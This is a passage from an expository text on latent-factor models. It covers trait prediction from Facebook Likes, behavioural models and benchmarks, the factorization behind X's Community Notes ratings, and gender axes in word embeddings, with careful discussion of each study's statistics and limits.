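The best-known study of this kind covers far more traits. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, analysed 58,466 American volunteers who had used the Facebook app myPersonality. Their table has a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, the musicians, products, slogans and other things that people had marked with Facebook's "Like" button. A cell holds 1 if the person liked the item and 0 otherwise. About 10 million cells, or 0.3%, hold a 1. Ordinary SVD works on this table because an absent Like counts as 0, rather than as a missing value like an unrated film. Kosinski and colleagues used it to reduce each person's Likes to 100 numbers, or components.

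The traits came in only after this step. For numeric traits such as age, they fitted a weighted sum of the components:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

For traits with two values they used logistic regression, which turns such a sum into a probability. They fitted the weights on nine tenths of the people, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group. For sexual orientation, drug use and whether the person's parents had stayed together, they had fewer labelled people and used only the first 30 components.

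The personality labels came from a 20-item test that volunteers took, which measured the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). Some volunteers also took an intelligence test. Age, sex, politics and religion came from Facebook profiles. The researchers judged ethnic origin from the profile pictures of 7,000 people and took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field. The number of labelled people ranged from 57,505 for sex to 766 for parental separation.

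| Trait with two values | AUC | Numeric trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 | Age | 0.75 |
| Sex | 0.93 | Density of friendship network | 0.52 |
| Sexual orientation, men | 0.88 | Size of friendship network | 0.47 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | Openness | 0.43 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | Extraversion | 0.40 |
| Sexual orientation, women | 0.75 | Intelligence | 0.39 |
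| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 0.65–0.73 | Other three personality traits | 0.29–0.30 |
| Parents together until the person was 21 | 0.60 | Satisfaction with life | 0.17 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks two people correctly when one comes from each group, so 0.5 is a coin toss. The abstract describes the 0.88 for men as correct discrimination "in 88% of cases", which is easy to misread as the share of men whom the model labels correctly. The labels put 4.3% of the men down as gay. If the model's scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that catches 80% of them also catches about 21% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag about 34 of the 43 gay men along with nearly 200 others, so only about one flag in seven would be right. (For the same reason, the 0.93 for sex is not comparable with the 77.8% from MovieLens.)

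Personality is harder to predict than age or sex, partly because questionnaires measure it imprecisely. When people took the openness test twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50. Predictions from Likes correlated with openness scores at 0.43, so Kosinski and colleagues conclude that someone's Likes are roughly as informative as the test. Under the standard theory of test reliability, a test that correlates with itself at 0.50 correlates with the underlying trait at √0.50, or about 0.71. Predictions from Likes would correlate with the trait at 0.43/0.71, or about 0.61. That is fairly close to the questionnaire, but for the other traits the prediction correlation was only about half the test's reliability. Two meta-analyses that *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises suggest that this general level of accuracy is typical.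 Average correlations between digital traces and the Big Five were 0.29 to 0.40 in one and about 0.3 in the other.

Few of the Likes that drive these predictions explicitly reveal the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an openly gay group, so the model had to rely on popular but weakly informative items, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Likes for thunderstorms, science and curly fries were among the best predictors of high intelligence. A single random Like predicts only slightly better than chance, and each further Like improves accuracy by a smaller amount. A latent trait that slightly affects many choices should produce this pattern.

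Facebook Likes and status updates also predict income. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019), predictions for 2,623 Americans correlated with their actual incomes at up to 0.43. Adding Likes and status updates to ordinary demographic data explained a further 6 to 16% of the variation in income, so they did more than reveal age and sex.

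### One component at a time

These results show that the traits can be decoded, but not that any trait corresponds to a single component, because every prediction used 30 or 100 components together. The accuracy would be the same whether one component matched age perfectly or all of them carried a little information about it.

To find out, one has to compare each component with each trait. *Mining Big Data to Extract Patterns and Predict Real-Life Outcomes* (Kosinski, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is a tutorial on such methods, published with a large set of Facebook data. Omelianenko (2017) used these data to make the comparison in *Applying Deep Machine Learning for psycho-demographic profiling of Internet users*. He kept Likes with at least 150 users and users with at least 50 Likes, which left 19,742 people and 8,523 Likes. He reduced the table to 50 components and rotated them with Varimax,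 the procedure that Rohe and Zeng studied.

Age, sex and political views correlated with the largest number of components, even after a rotation meant to make each component simple. This makes sense if, for example, men and women differ in which music, sports, shops and jokes they like, and each of these subjects has its own component. The three traits were also among the easiest to predict. The AUC was 0.94 for sex and 0.68 for politics, and the correlation was 0.61 for age. The political figure is less reliable because Omelianenko had to fill in missing party preferences statistically. The correlation was 0.44 for openness and between 0.24 and 0.30 for the other four personality traits.

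The components also capture much that the demographic labels miss. *Psycho-Demographic Analysis of the Facebook Rainbow Campaign* (2016) used 50 Like components to predict who would join a campaign on Facebook. The components reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for sex, 0.55 for the user's state and 0.53 for age. Adding personality and political and religious views raised the AUC only to 0.76.

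### Life events and laboratory choices

Newer models use a sequence of events instead of a table. Savcisens and colleagues built life2vec, described in 2024, from Danish registers. The model processes a person's jobs, income and contacts with the health service as a series of events, much as a language model processes words, and the researchers trained it to fill in events they had hidden. They then trained it further on labelled examples to predict early death and answers to personality questions. Because this second step uses labels, success at it is again evidence of decodability.

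Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training an existing 70-billion-parameter language model on records of psychological experiments. Anything Centaur represents about a new person must come from the text it is given about them, such as a description or their earlier choices.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur and 19 other language models on twelve tasks. Most of the material came from economic games and a 50-question Big Five questionnaire. In one task, a model predicts a person's answer to one question from their age, sex and other demographic details. In another, it uses the person's answers to all the other questions instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right 30.7% of the time in the first task and 49.0% in the second, while Centaur was right 24.7% and 36.1% of the time. A person's other answers are a much better guide than demographics, which is what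 we should expect if the answers share latent traits that demographics capture only loosely.

Inferring the traits themselves was still difficult. The best model predicted a person's age from all five personality scores with an average error of 9.1 years.

The benchmark also separates predicting individuals from reproducing the spread of answers in a population. Centaur ranked second of the 20 models on the spread but 18th on individuals. Its predictions varied 93% as much as people's real answers, measured by the standard deviation, whereas those of the leading general-purpose models varied only 53 to 70% as much. Huang and colleagues then trained two open models on about 650,000 further examples of behaviour. The match to the population improved by 46 to 63%, and predictions for individuals by 4 to 12%. Training on behaviour can evidently teach a model how much people differ without teaching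 it nearly as much about who is who. An axis of human traits is useful for individual prediction only if the model can also work out where a particular person belongs on it. (BehaviorBench scores answers, so it cannot show whether such an axis exists inside any of these models.)

### PsyWorld's 133 tests

In *PsyWorld*, Qin, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked for psychological traits inside a model of behaviour and did not find them. They used recordings of 313 people playing a computer game in which players walk through rooms, collect coins and sometimes teleport. The participants had also filled in questionnaires about stress, anxiety, depression, motivation and similar traits. The model predicts what kind of action a player will take next, such as heading for a coin or the next door.

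During training, an encoder assigns each change in the game from one moment to the next to one of 128 codes, each a list of 64 numbers. Another part of the model learns to predict the code from the player's questionnaire profile, the current state of the game and the current action. The model then uses the predicted code to help forecast the next state and action. For 48 players who were not in the training data, it predicted the next action correctly 90.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common action would have been right 73.9% of the time.

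Only 19 codes were in use. Qin and colleagues correlated how often each player's predictions used each code with the player's scores on seven psychological scales, for a total of 133 tests. About seven of these would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. No correlation remained significant after the correction. Those that had passed the uncorrected threshold were small, at about 0.11 to 0.19.

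The result does count against the simple reading that one code means "anxious" and another "depressed". With roughly 297 players per test, a correlation must reach about 0.2 to remain significant after the correction if no other correlation does, and a true correlation of 0.3 would do so more than nine times in ten. The tests could easily have missed weaker correlations, which could add up. If ten mutually uncorrelated codes each correlated at 0.12 with a trait, a probe using all ten would reach a correlation of about 0.38, close to what Kosinski and colleagues got for extraversion from 100 components. Testing codes one at a time therefore reveals little about whether a trait can be decoded from all of them together.

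The model's design limits the result even more. PsyWorld receives the questionnaire profile as an input, so the codes do not have to store it. A film recommender has no such input, so it can represent a trait that affects ratings only in its factors. The codes also summarise what changes from moment to moment, while a player's traits stay the same. Qin and colleagues conclude only that the codes do not seem to reduce to individual questionnaire scales. A fairer test of whether behaviour alone reveals these traits would withhold the questionnaires from the model, give each player a list of numbers fitted only to that player's actions, and then try to predict the questionnaire scores from the list.

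## Ratings of fact-checks on X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, fits a model closely related to the film recommender to ratings of fact-checks. X shows everyone the fact-checks that people at all positions on the model's axis rate highly, whereas a film recommender uses its axes to find films that suit a particular viewer.

In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. When the system started in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). But contributors tended to approve of notes by people on their own side, so a large enough faction could get its notes published. On 28 February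 2022 the company switched to a rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Meta requires the same agreement for notes on its own platforms, as it explains in *Community Notes*.

### Separating helpfulness from side

As Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes it, the core of the system predicts each rating with

predicted rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

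where Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The first three terms correspond to the average, the viewer's bias and the film's bias in the film model. The two *f* terms, called factors, place the rater and the note on the model's only axis. X decides what to publish mainly by *i*(note), the note's intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note once the raters' leniency and side are accounted for.

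The model has no information about what a note says or how its raters vote in elections. As with film viewers, it gives similar factors to people who rate alike and factors with opposite signs to people who keep disagreeing.

Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and every rater has a factor of +1 or −1. If everyone on both sides rates a note Helpful, an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0 reproduce the ratings. Now suppose nine raters at +1 rate another note Helpful and one rater at −1 does not. An intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.5 reproduce all ten ratings, since 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0. This note would have passed the old majority rule with 90% approval. X now publishes a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of Helpful ratings. The first note meets both thresholds,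 but the second fails because its intercept is 0.

If nobody at −1 had rated the second note, it would be impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether it was good or partisan, because any intercept and factor that add up to 0.5 would fit. The model also penalizes large values, so it would choose the pair with the smallest total penalty. X multiplies squared intercepts by 0.15 and squared factors by only 0.03, so that pair is an intercept of about 0.08 and a factor of about 0.42. Equal penalties would have given 0.25 for each. The model therefore treats support from one side as partisan until the other side has rated the note too.

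The same penalty makes it harder for notes with few ratings to reach a high intercept. Laprevotte calculates that it is equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. To reach an intercept of 0.40, a note with nine real ratings needs them to exceed the rest of the model's prediction by an average of about 0.80, while a note with fifty needs an average of about 0.47.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that X had displayed only 10% of 437,396 notes, and that 30.2% of those later disappeared. After a note appeared, people whose past ratings resembled the writer's gave it more support, while people with opposite rating histories gave it more negative ratings. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none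 of 24,000 votes. Users wrote fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because the raters could not agree. The intercept measures agreement across the axis, which is often a good sign of accuracy but isn't the same as accuracy.

### Comparing the factor with left and right

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026; released in an earlier version in 2025 as *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*) compared the factor with outside measures of politics in 13 countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refitted X's model to 133 million ratings of 1.45 million notes. Because contributors' accounts are anonymous, they looked at who had written the posts that the notes were attached to.

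In the United States the match is close. 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. (Raters on the left also have negative factors, because notes that criticise Republicans appeal to them.) As a second check, independent of the posts, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 109 American news outlets and averaged the factors of the contributors who cited each one in their notes. These averages correlated at 0.744 with ratings of the outlets' political bias by the company Ad Fontes Media.

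For the international comparison, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti placed X accounts on three political axes based on which members of parliament they follow. The first axis is the one that best explains who follows whom. The other two come from a survey in which experts rated parties from left to right and by how strongly the parties criticise elites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then tested how well an account's position on each axis predicts whether the notes under its posts have positive or negative factors. The table gives the AUC for seven of the 13 countries, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

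| Country | Main axis of following | Left–right | Anti-elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spain | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The factor tracks left and right in most of these countries, but in Argentina it tracks attitudes to elites much better. In Brazil neither survey scale does as well as the main axis of following. The factor seems to pick up whatever divides a country's politics most, which is usually but not always left against right. (The American figures are identical presumably because, with only two parties, every scale puts accounts in the same order.)

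X fits a single factor for the whole world, so any country's left could in principle have ended up at the positive end. This did not happen in any of the 13 countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute the consistent orientation to people who rate notes from several countries and so link the national divisions. Of those who had rated a Japanese note, 59.6% had also rated an American one.

Bertani and colleagues warn against treating the factor as a direct measure of ideology, since it is inferred from ratings and may include other disagreements. They fitted the model separately to ratings from before and after the switch away from majority rule. Raters' positions formed two clusters in both periods, but the clusters were less distinct after the switch, even among contributors who had been active throughout. Other things changed on the platform in those months, so the new rule may not be the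 cause. If it is, people's positions partly reflect how they rate under a particular rule, much as some senators' ideal points moved when they took on a new role.

### Testing for a second axis

X's engineers gave the model one axis to avoid overfitting and expected to add more as the data grew. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one axis is enough by refitting the model with two factors for each rater and note. They used 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, from X's public data of 14 June 2026.

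To decide how many axes the data support, they hid 2% of the ratings and predicted them using models with zero to three axes. A model with no axes has only the baseline and the intercepts. X keeps only its latest release online, and the June file disappeared before they finished testing three axes, so the complete comparison uses a smaller July release with 55.7 million ratings. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on the scale from 0 to 1.

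| Number of axes | Error, July data | Improvement from the last axis added | Error, June data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | | 0.3759 |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 | 0.2936 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 | 0.2784 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 | not completed |

The second axis reduces the error by 6.0%, about a quarter as much in absolute terms as the first axis does. It also reduced the error in each of five other random splits of the data. The third axis reduces the error by only 0.3%, which could be a weak real pattern or leftover overfitting.

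Chuai and colleagues wanted a detailed description of particular raters, so they gave each rater 200 numbers and removed the penalties. Their model reproduced the ratings it was fitted to almost perfectly, scoring 0.962 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy. But a model with that many numbers per person can memorise many of the ratings, so we can't infer from the score how many of the 200 axes are real.

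Shares of variance can mislead just as badly. Andreou and Sirivianos kept each rater's list of notes but shuffled the ratings at random among all the rater–note pairs. This destroyed any connection between who rated a note and what rating it got, so there was no axis to find. They then fitted a model with two axes. The axes split the variance 50/50, even though the model predicted hidden ratings no better than one with no axes (its error was 0.0002 higher).

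Each axis gets about half in the scrambled data because no direction is better than any other. The two shares always add up to 100%, even if the axes are useless, because each share is a fraction of the variation in the notes' fitted positions. In the four-person table near the start, an axis's share was instead a fraction of all the variation in the answers.

The shares in the real data are therefore weak evidence on their own. They were 57.4% and 42.6% for the two axes in the June data, and 36.1%, 33.0% and 30.9% for the three axes in the July data. In the held-out test, the third axis contributed about a twentieth as much as the second, even though its share was almost as large. Dividing by the total variation in the ratings would help but wouldn't remove the problem, because an axis fitted to noise still accounts for some of the noise.

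### Is it trust in institutions?

Andreou and Sirivianos used SVD to fix the rotation of the two axes. They then sorted about a fifth of the notes into ten topics by keyword and named the axes based on where the topics fell along them. Eight of the topics are shown here.

| Topic | Average position, first axis | Average distance from zero, first axis | Average position, second axis | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
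| Scams and fraud | −0.003 | 0.267 | −0.046 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.077 | 0.307 | −0.195 | 12.6% |
| Guns | −0.065 | 0.431 | −0.034 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.212 | 0.438 | −0.194 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.127 | 0.483 | −0.086 | 8.7% |
| Elections | −0.002 | 0.495 | −0.047 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.039 | 0.530 | −0.025 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | −0.094 | 0.403 | −0.091 | 6.3% |

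Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left versus right, because notes on immigration, elections and climate are far from zero on it and notes on scams are close to zero. COVID and Ukraine are the most extreme topics on the second axis. They call this axis trust in institutions, because people arguing about these two topics disagree about whether to believe health agencies, governments and mainstream news, as well as about party politics.

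Among the partisan topics, guns and Gaza have negative average positions on the first axis, while COVID, Ukraine, climate and immigration have positive ones. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that the axis does not match a single familiar left–right line-up. That conclusion may rely too heavily on the averages. Notes on elections average almost exactly zero, although they are among the most divisive, because notes favoured by one side cancel out notes favoured by the other. A topic's average could be negative simply because one side's supporters wrote more of the notes. Gun notes also spread out almost entirely along the first axis, as notes on immigration and elections do. Notes on Gaza are harder to reconcile with a left–right axis, since they run diagonally and spread about as far along the second axis as along the first.

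A second axis might also only reflect which notes are about COVID or Ukraine. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed both topics and learned the raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings on the other eight topics. They then fixed those positions, used half the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half.

| Topic left out | Error with no axes | Error with one axis | Error with two axes |
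|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second axis improved the predictions more than the first did. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the second-axis positions among the raters. So people's ratings of notes on guns, climate or scams help predict their ratings of notes on vaccines, even after accounting for their position on the first axis. The model has to predict which people will like a note, so knowing only that the note is contentious would not be enough.

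This is strong evidence that raters have a second consistent viewpoint, but not that this viewpoint is trust in institutions. The second axis learned without COVID and Ukraine correlates only weakly with the main fit's second axis (0.26), and equally weakly with its first (−0.26). The two axes in the smaller fit were also nearly equally strong, so the data hardly determined their rotation. So the axis that transfers may not be the one Andreou and Sirivianos named.

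They had no direct measure of anyone's trust. They support the name "trust in institutions" by pointing out that note authors tend to write notes on their own side of the second axis (the correlation is 0.358), but almost any lasting difference of opinion would produce this pattern. The anti-elite results from Argentina and elsewhere are more relevant, though they concern X's single factor. The second axis may also be partly regional, since X's grouping of raters by country, region or language explains 7.1% of the variation in active raters' positions on it. The name is a reasonable guess that a survey of raters could test.

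### What one axis leaves out

A note can win agreement between left and right and still divide people along the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos took the least divisive fifth of notes on the first axis and sorted them by their distance from zero on the second. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the fifth nearest to zero and 11.7% of the fifth furthest away.

The minimum of 100 ratings matters because notes far out on the second axis get fewer ratings, which by itself makes them less likely to be published. Without any minimum, the drop is much steeper, from 45.8% to 2.7%.

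Adding a second axis to X's model would probably not get these notes published under the current rule, because their intercepts are low in the two-axis fit as well. It would, however, describe them better. In a one-axis model they look like uncontroversial notes that people find rather unhelpful, whereas the two-axis model also shows that people at one end of the second axis support them. Whether X should use that information is a matter of policy. X would publish fewer notes if it required agreement along both axes, and more if agreement along either were enough.

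### Where is neutral?

The intercept has a more basic problem that adding axes doesn't solve. It is supposed to measure how helpful a note is apart from its politics, as a neutral rater would judge it. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that the ratings cannot show which position is neutral.

A simplified version of the formula is rating = quality + reviewer's ideology × note's leaning. Suppose note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1), note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (+1), and three reviewers have ideologies of −0.5, 0 and 2. If the zero point of the ideology scale moves up by 1, every reviewer's number falls by 1. To keep the ratings the same, each note's leaning has to be added to its quality, so A's quality becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and B's becomes 0.6 + 1 = 1.6.

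| Reviewer's ideology, before → after | Rating of A, before | Rating of A, after | Rating of B, before | Rating of B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 → −1.5 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | −0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 |
| 0 → −1 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 |
| 2 → 1 | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 | 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 |

All six ratings are unchanged, but B is now the better note. No method that uses only the ratings can determine which version is right, and more ratings from the same kind of data would not help.

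In models of roll-call votes, we can likewise move the zero point for legislators' ideal points, and each bill's intercept changes to compensate. This does no harm because nobody uses that intercept to measure the bill's merit. On X, however, a note's intercept is treated as a measure of its merit and determines whether the note is published.

The penalties also determine where the model puts zero. Because large factors are penalised, the fit pulls zero towards the average reviewer. Gamba and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions (one is that good notes lean left as often as right), zero ends up part of the way between true neutrality and that average. In the example, the average reviewer is at 0.5. If zero moved all the way there, A's quality would be 0.3 and B's 1.1. These are the two notes' average ratings, so the model would rank them just as a plain average of everyone's ratings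 does. Under the same assumptions, a heavier penalty on quality keeps zero closer to true neutrality. The five-to-one ratio between X's penalties, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe as arbitrary, therefore affects whose view counts as neutral.

Gamba and colleagues tested their result on simulated ratings, since nobody knows the true quality of real notes. How much the result matters on X depends on how far the average contributor is from neutral. Contributors choose to take part, and X publishes nothing about their politics. The limit on a note's factor gives some protection. A shift in the zero point changes a note's intercept by the shift times the note's factor, so a shift of 0.2 changes the intercept of a note that X could publish by less than 0.1.

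Other remedies need information from outside the ratings. X could have experts judge a sample of notes and set the zero point to match their judgments, although the experts' point of view would then define neutrality. Gamba and colleagues also suggest using features of the note itself, such as whether it cites sources, because these don't depend on the zero point.

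## Word embeddings and online communities

The models of legislators, viewers and raters had a row for each person. Researchers can factor text in the same way by giving each word a row. The axes then order words by how people use them. A gender axis therefore reflects what writers associate with women and men, and does not measure the writers' own sex.

### How word2vec learns from neighbouring words

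The best-known program for this, word2vec, dates from 2013. It gives every word an embedding, usually of about 300 numbers, and learns all of them from which words occur near each other. In the version called skip-gram with negative sampling, each word gets two lists: *w* for when it is the word under consideration, and *c* for when it is a neighbour of another word. The program moves through a text and collects pairs consisting of a word and a neighbour a few positions away at most. For every real pair, it also makes *k* fake ones by combining the word with neighbours drawn at random from the whole text. It estimates the chance that a pair is real as

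P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*c*))

and keeps adjusting the numbers to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones. Words with similar neighbours get similar lists. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" end up close together even if they never occur in the same sentence.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which numbers this procedure aims for. Suppose a pair turns up *a* times among the real pairs and *b* times among the fake ones. The best estimate is then *a*/(*a* + *b*), which requires e^(*w*·*c*) = *a*/*b*. The random draws produce each pair about *k* times as often as chance would predict from how common the two words are. Taking logarithms gives

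*w*·*c* = log(actual count ÷ count expected by chance) − log *k*

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often.

If a text has 1,000,000 pairs, with "nurse" as the main word in 1,000 and "she" as the neighbour in 10,000, the number of "nurse" and "she" pairs expected by chance is 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10. An actual count of 40 gives a PMI of log 4, or 1.39. If "he" is the neighbour in 20,000 pairs, 20 pairs with "nurse" are expected by chance, and an actual count of 10 gives a PMI of log 0.5, or −0.69. With *k* = 5, word2vec's target values are lower by log 5, or 1.61, which gives 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22 for "she" and −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30 for "he". The shift is the same in every cell, so the value for "nurse" is still 2.08 higher with "she" than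 with "he".

word2vec is therefore a form of matrix factorization, although nobody ever writes out the table. The formula is exact only if the lists are long enough to reproduce every cell. With shorter lists the model has to compromise, and it fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) writes this as a weighted sum of squared errors, which resembles the total that Koren and colleagues minimised for film ratings. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with 1,000 numbers per word, its training score was still 6 to 7% away from the theoretical optimum.

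Recent work extends the result to models that predict the next word from all the words before it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) argue in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that such models factor a centred table of which words ever follow which contexts, and learn its strongest axes first. In a small artificial data set about organisms, the first axis separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. Their theory assumes that each context can be represented by whatever numbers fit best, which a real network can only approximate.

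### Building an axis from pairs of words

Soon after word2vec appeared, its users noticed that they could do arithmetic with the embeddings. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", which suggests that the difference between "woman" and "man" lies along a gender axis.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used this idea to look for stereotypes in a public word2vec embedding of Google News articles. They scaled every word's list of numbers to length 1 and subtracted "he" from "she". Suppose each list has only two numbers, with "she" at (0.6, 0.8) and "he" at (−0.6, 0.8). The difference is (1.2, 0), because the 0.8 they share cancels out, and scaling it to length 1 gives the axis (1, 0). If "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96), its projection onto this axis is 0.28 × 1 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.28, which is on the female side.

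In the real embedding, the occupations nearest the female end were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest the male end were maestro, skipper and protege. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex when they think it unusual, so raw counts of these phrases would have linked "nurse" more closely with "male". The embedding still puts "nurse" nearer to "female", because a word's position depends on all the contexts in which it occurs.

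A single pair of words can mislead because words have several meanings ("man" can mean humankind, or be a verb). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, such as "mother" and "father", and ran PCA on the ten differences. One component accounted for most of the variation. The researchers had picked each pair because it contrasts female with male, and the PCA covered only those ten differences, so the result does not show that gender is the leading axis of the whole embedding.

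### Checks against job statistics and surveys

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test for word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. In the original test, people sort words more quickly when the required pairings match their associations. The adaptation used GloVe, a relative of word2vec, trained on 840 billion words and symbols from the web. A word's score is its average similarity to one set of words, such as "female" and "woman", minus its average similarity to an opposing set. To compare two groups of words, they took the difference between the groups' average scores and divided it by the standard deviation of all the scores.

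This effect size can't exceed 2. It was 1.50 for flowers being more pleasant than insects, and 1.81 for male names being closer to career words and female names to family words. The original career test, with 38,797 people, had an effect size of 0.72, but the two figures are not comparable. One measures differences among people and the other differences among eight male and eight female names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also compared scores for 50 occupations and 50 androgynous first names with official statistics on how many of the people concerned were women. (*Science* published a revised version in 2017, and its title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, no longer includes "necessarily".)

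Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, added a historical dimension. They took an embedding for each decade of the twentieth century and compared occupation words with US census records. An occupation's score is the difference between its average distances from male and female words. In every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, the scores tracked the share of women in each occupation, and the relationship stayed much the same. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% female, whichever decade the text came from. From the 1950s to the 1990s the average score moved steadily towards zero as more women entered these occupations. (Adjectives changed too, with the sharpest break around the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s.)

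For a more direct check, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 Americans to rate 59 things, among them foods, sports, jobs and first names, on scales from 0 to 100. One scale ran from very feminine to very masculine, another from working class to upper class, and a third from White to African American. They then built matching axes in four embeddings by averaging six to ten word pairs for each, such as "richest" and "poorest" for class. (For race in one of the embeddings only four pairs were usable.)

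| Study | What the axis ordered | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Occupations, by gender | Crowd ratings of stereotypes | 0.51 |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 50 occupations, by gender | Percentage of women, 2015 | 0.90 |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | 50 androgynous names, by gender | Percentage of women, 1990 | 0.84 |
| Garg and colleagues | Occupations, by gender | Share of women, 2015 (log scale) | 0.68 |
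| Garg and colleagues | Occupations, by gender | Crowd ratings of stereotypes | 0.81 |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | 59 items, by gender | Survey | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | 59 items, by class | Survey | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | 59 items, by race | Survey | 0.17 to 0.70 |

In most of these comparisons, the embeddings correlate strongly with survey ratings for gender. The correlations for class are weaker, perhaps because people agree less about it. Survey ratings for class and race varied more than those for gender. "Rich" and "poor" may also summarise class less well than "he" and "she" summarise gender. The correlation for race depends heavily on the text. It was 0.70 in Google News and only 0.17 in an embedding of Google's digitised books, which include many technical reports.

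Stereotypes about jobs follow job statistics, so an embedding that matches the statistics could be recording either one. Garg and colleagues tried to separate the two by predicting the Google News scores from both the crowd ratings and the actual share of women, and only the crowd ratings remained significant. Techno music is a similar case for race, because historians trace it partly to Black artists in 1980s Detroit, but both the embedding and the survey respondents placed it towards the White end. The gender and race axes seem to measure what people associate with a group, which often coincides with the facts.

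### The choice of words

The table gives reason to be cautious about any single figure. The correlation between occupation scores and the share of women was 0.90 in one study and 0.68 in another. For crowd ratings, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51, while Garg and colleagues found 0.81 using the same ratings, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected, and the same Google News embedding. Garg and colleagues used lists of gendered words instead of one pair, a different formula, a different type of correlation, and only the occupations that also appeared in the census data. Any of these choices could have contributed to the gap.

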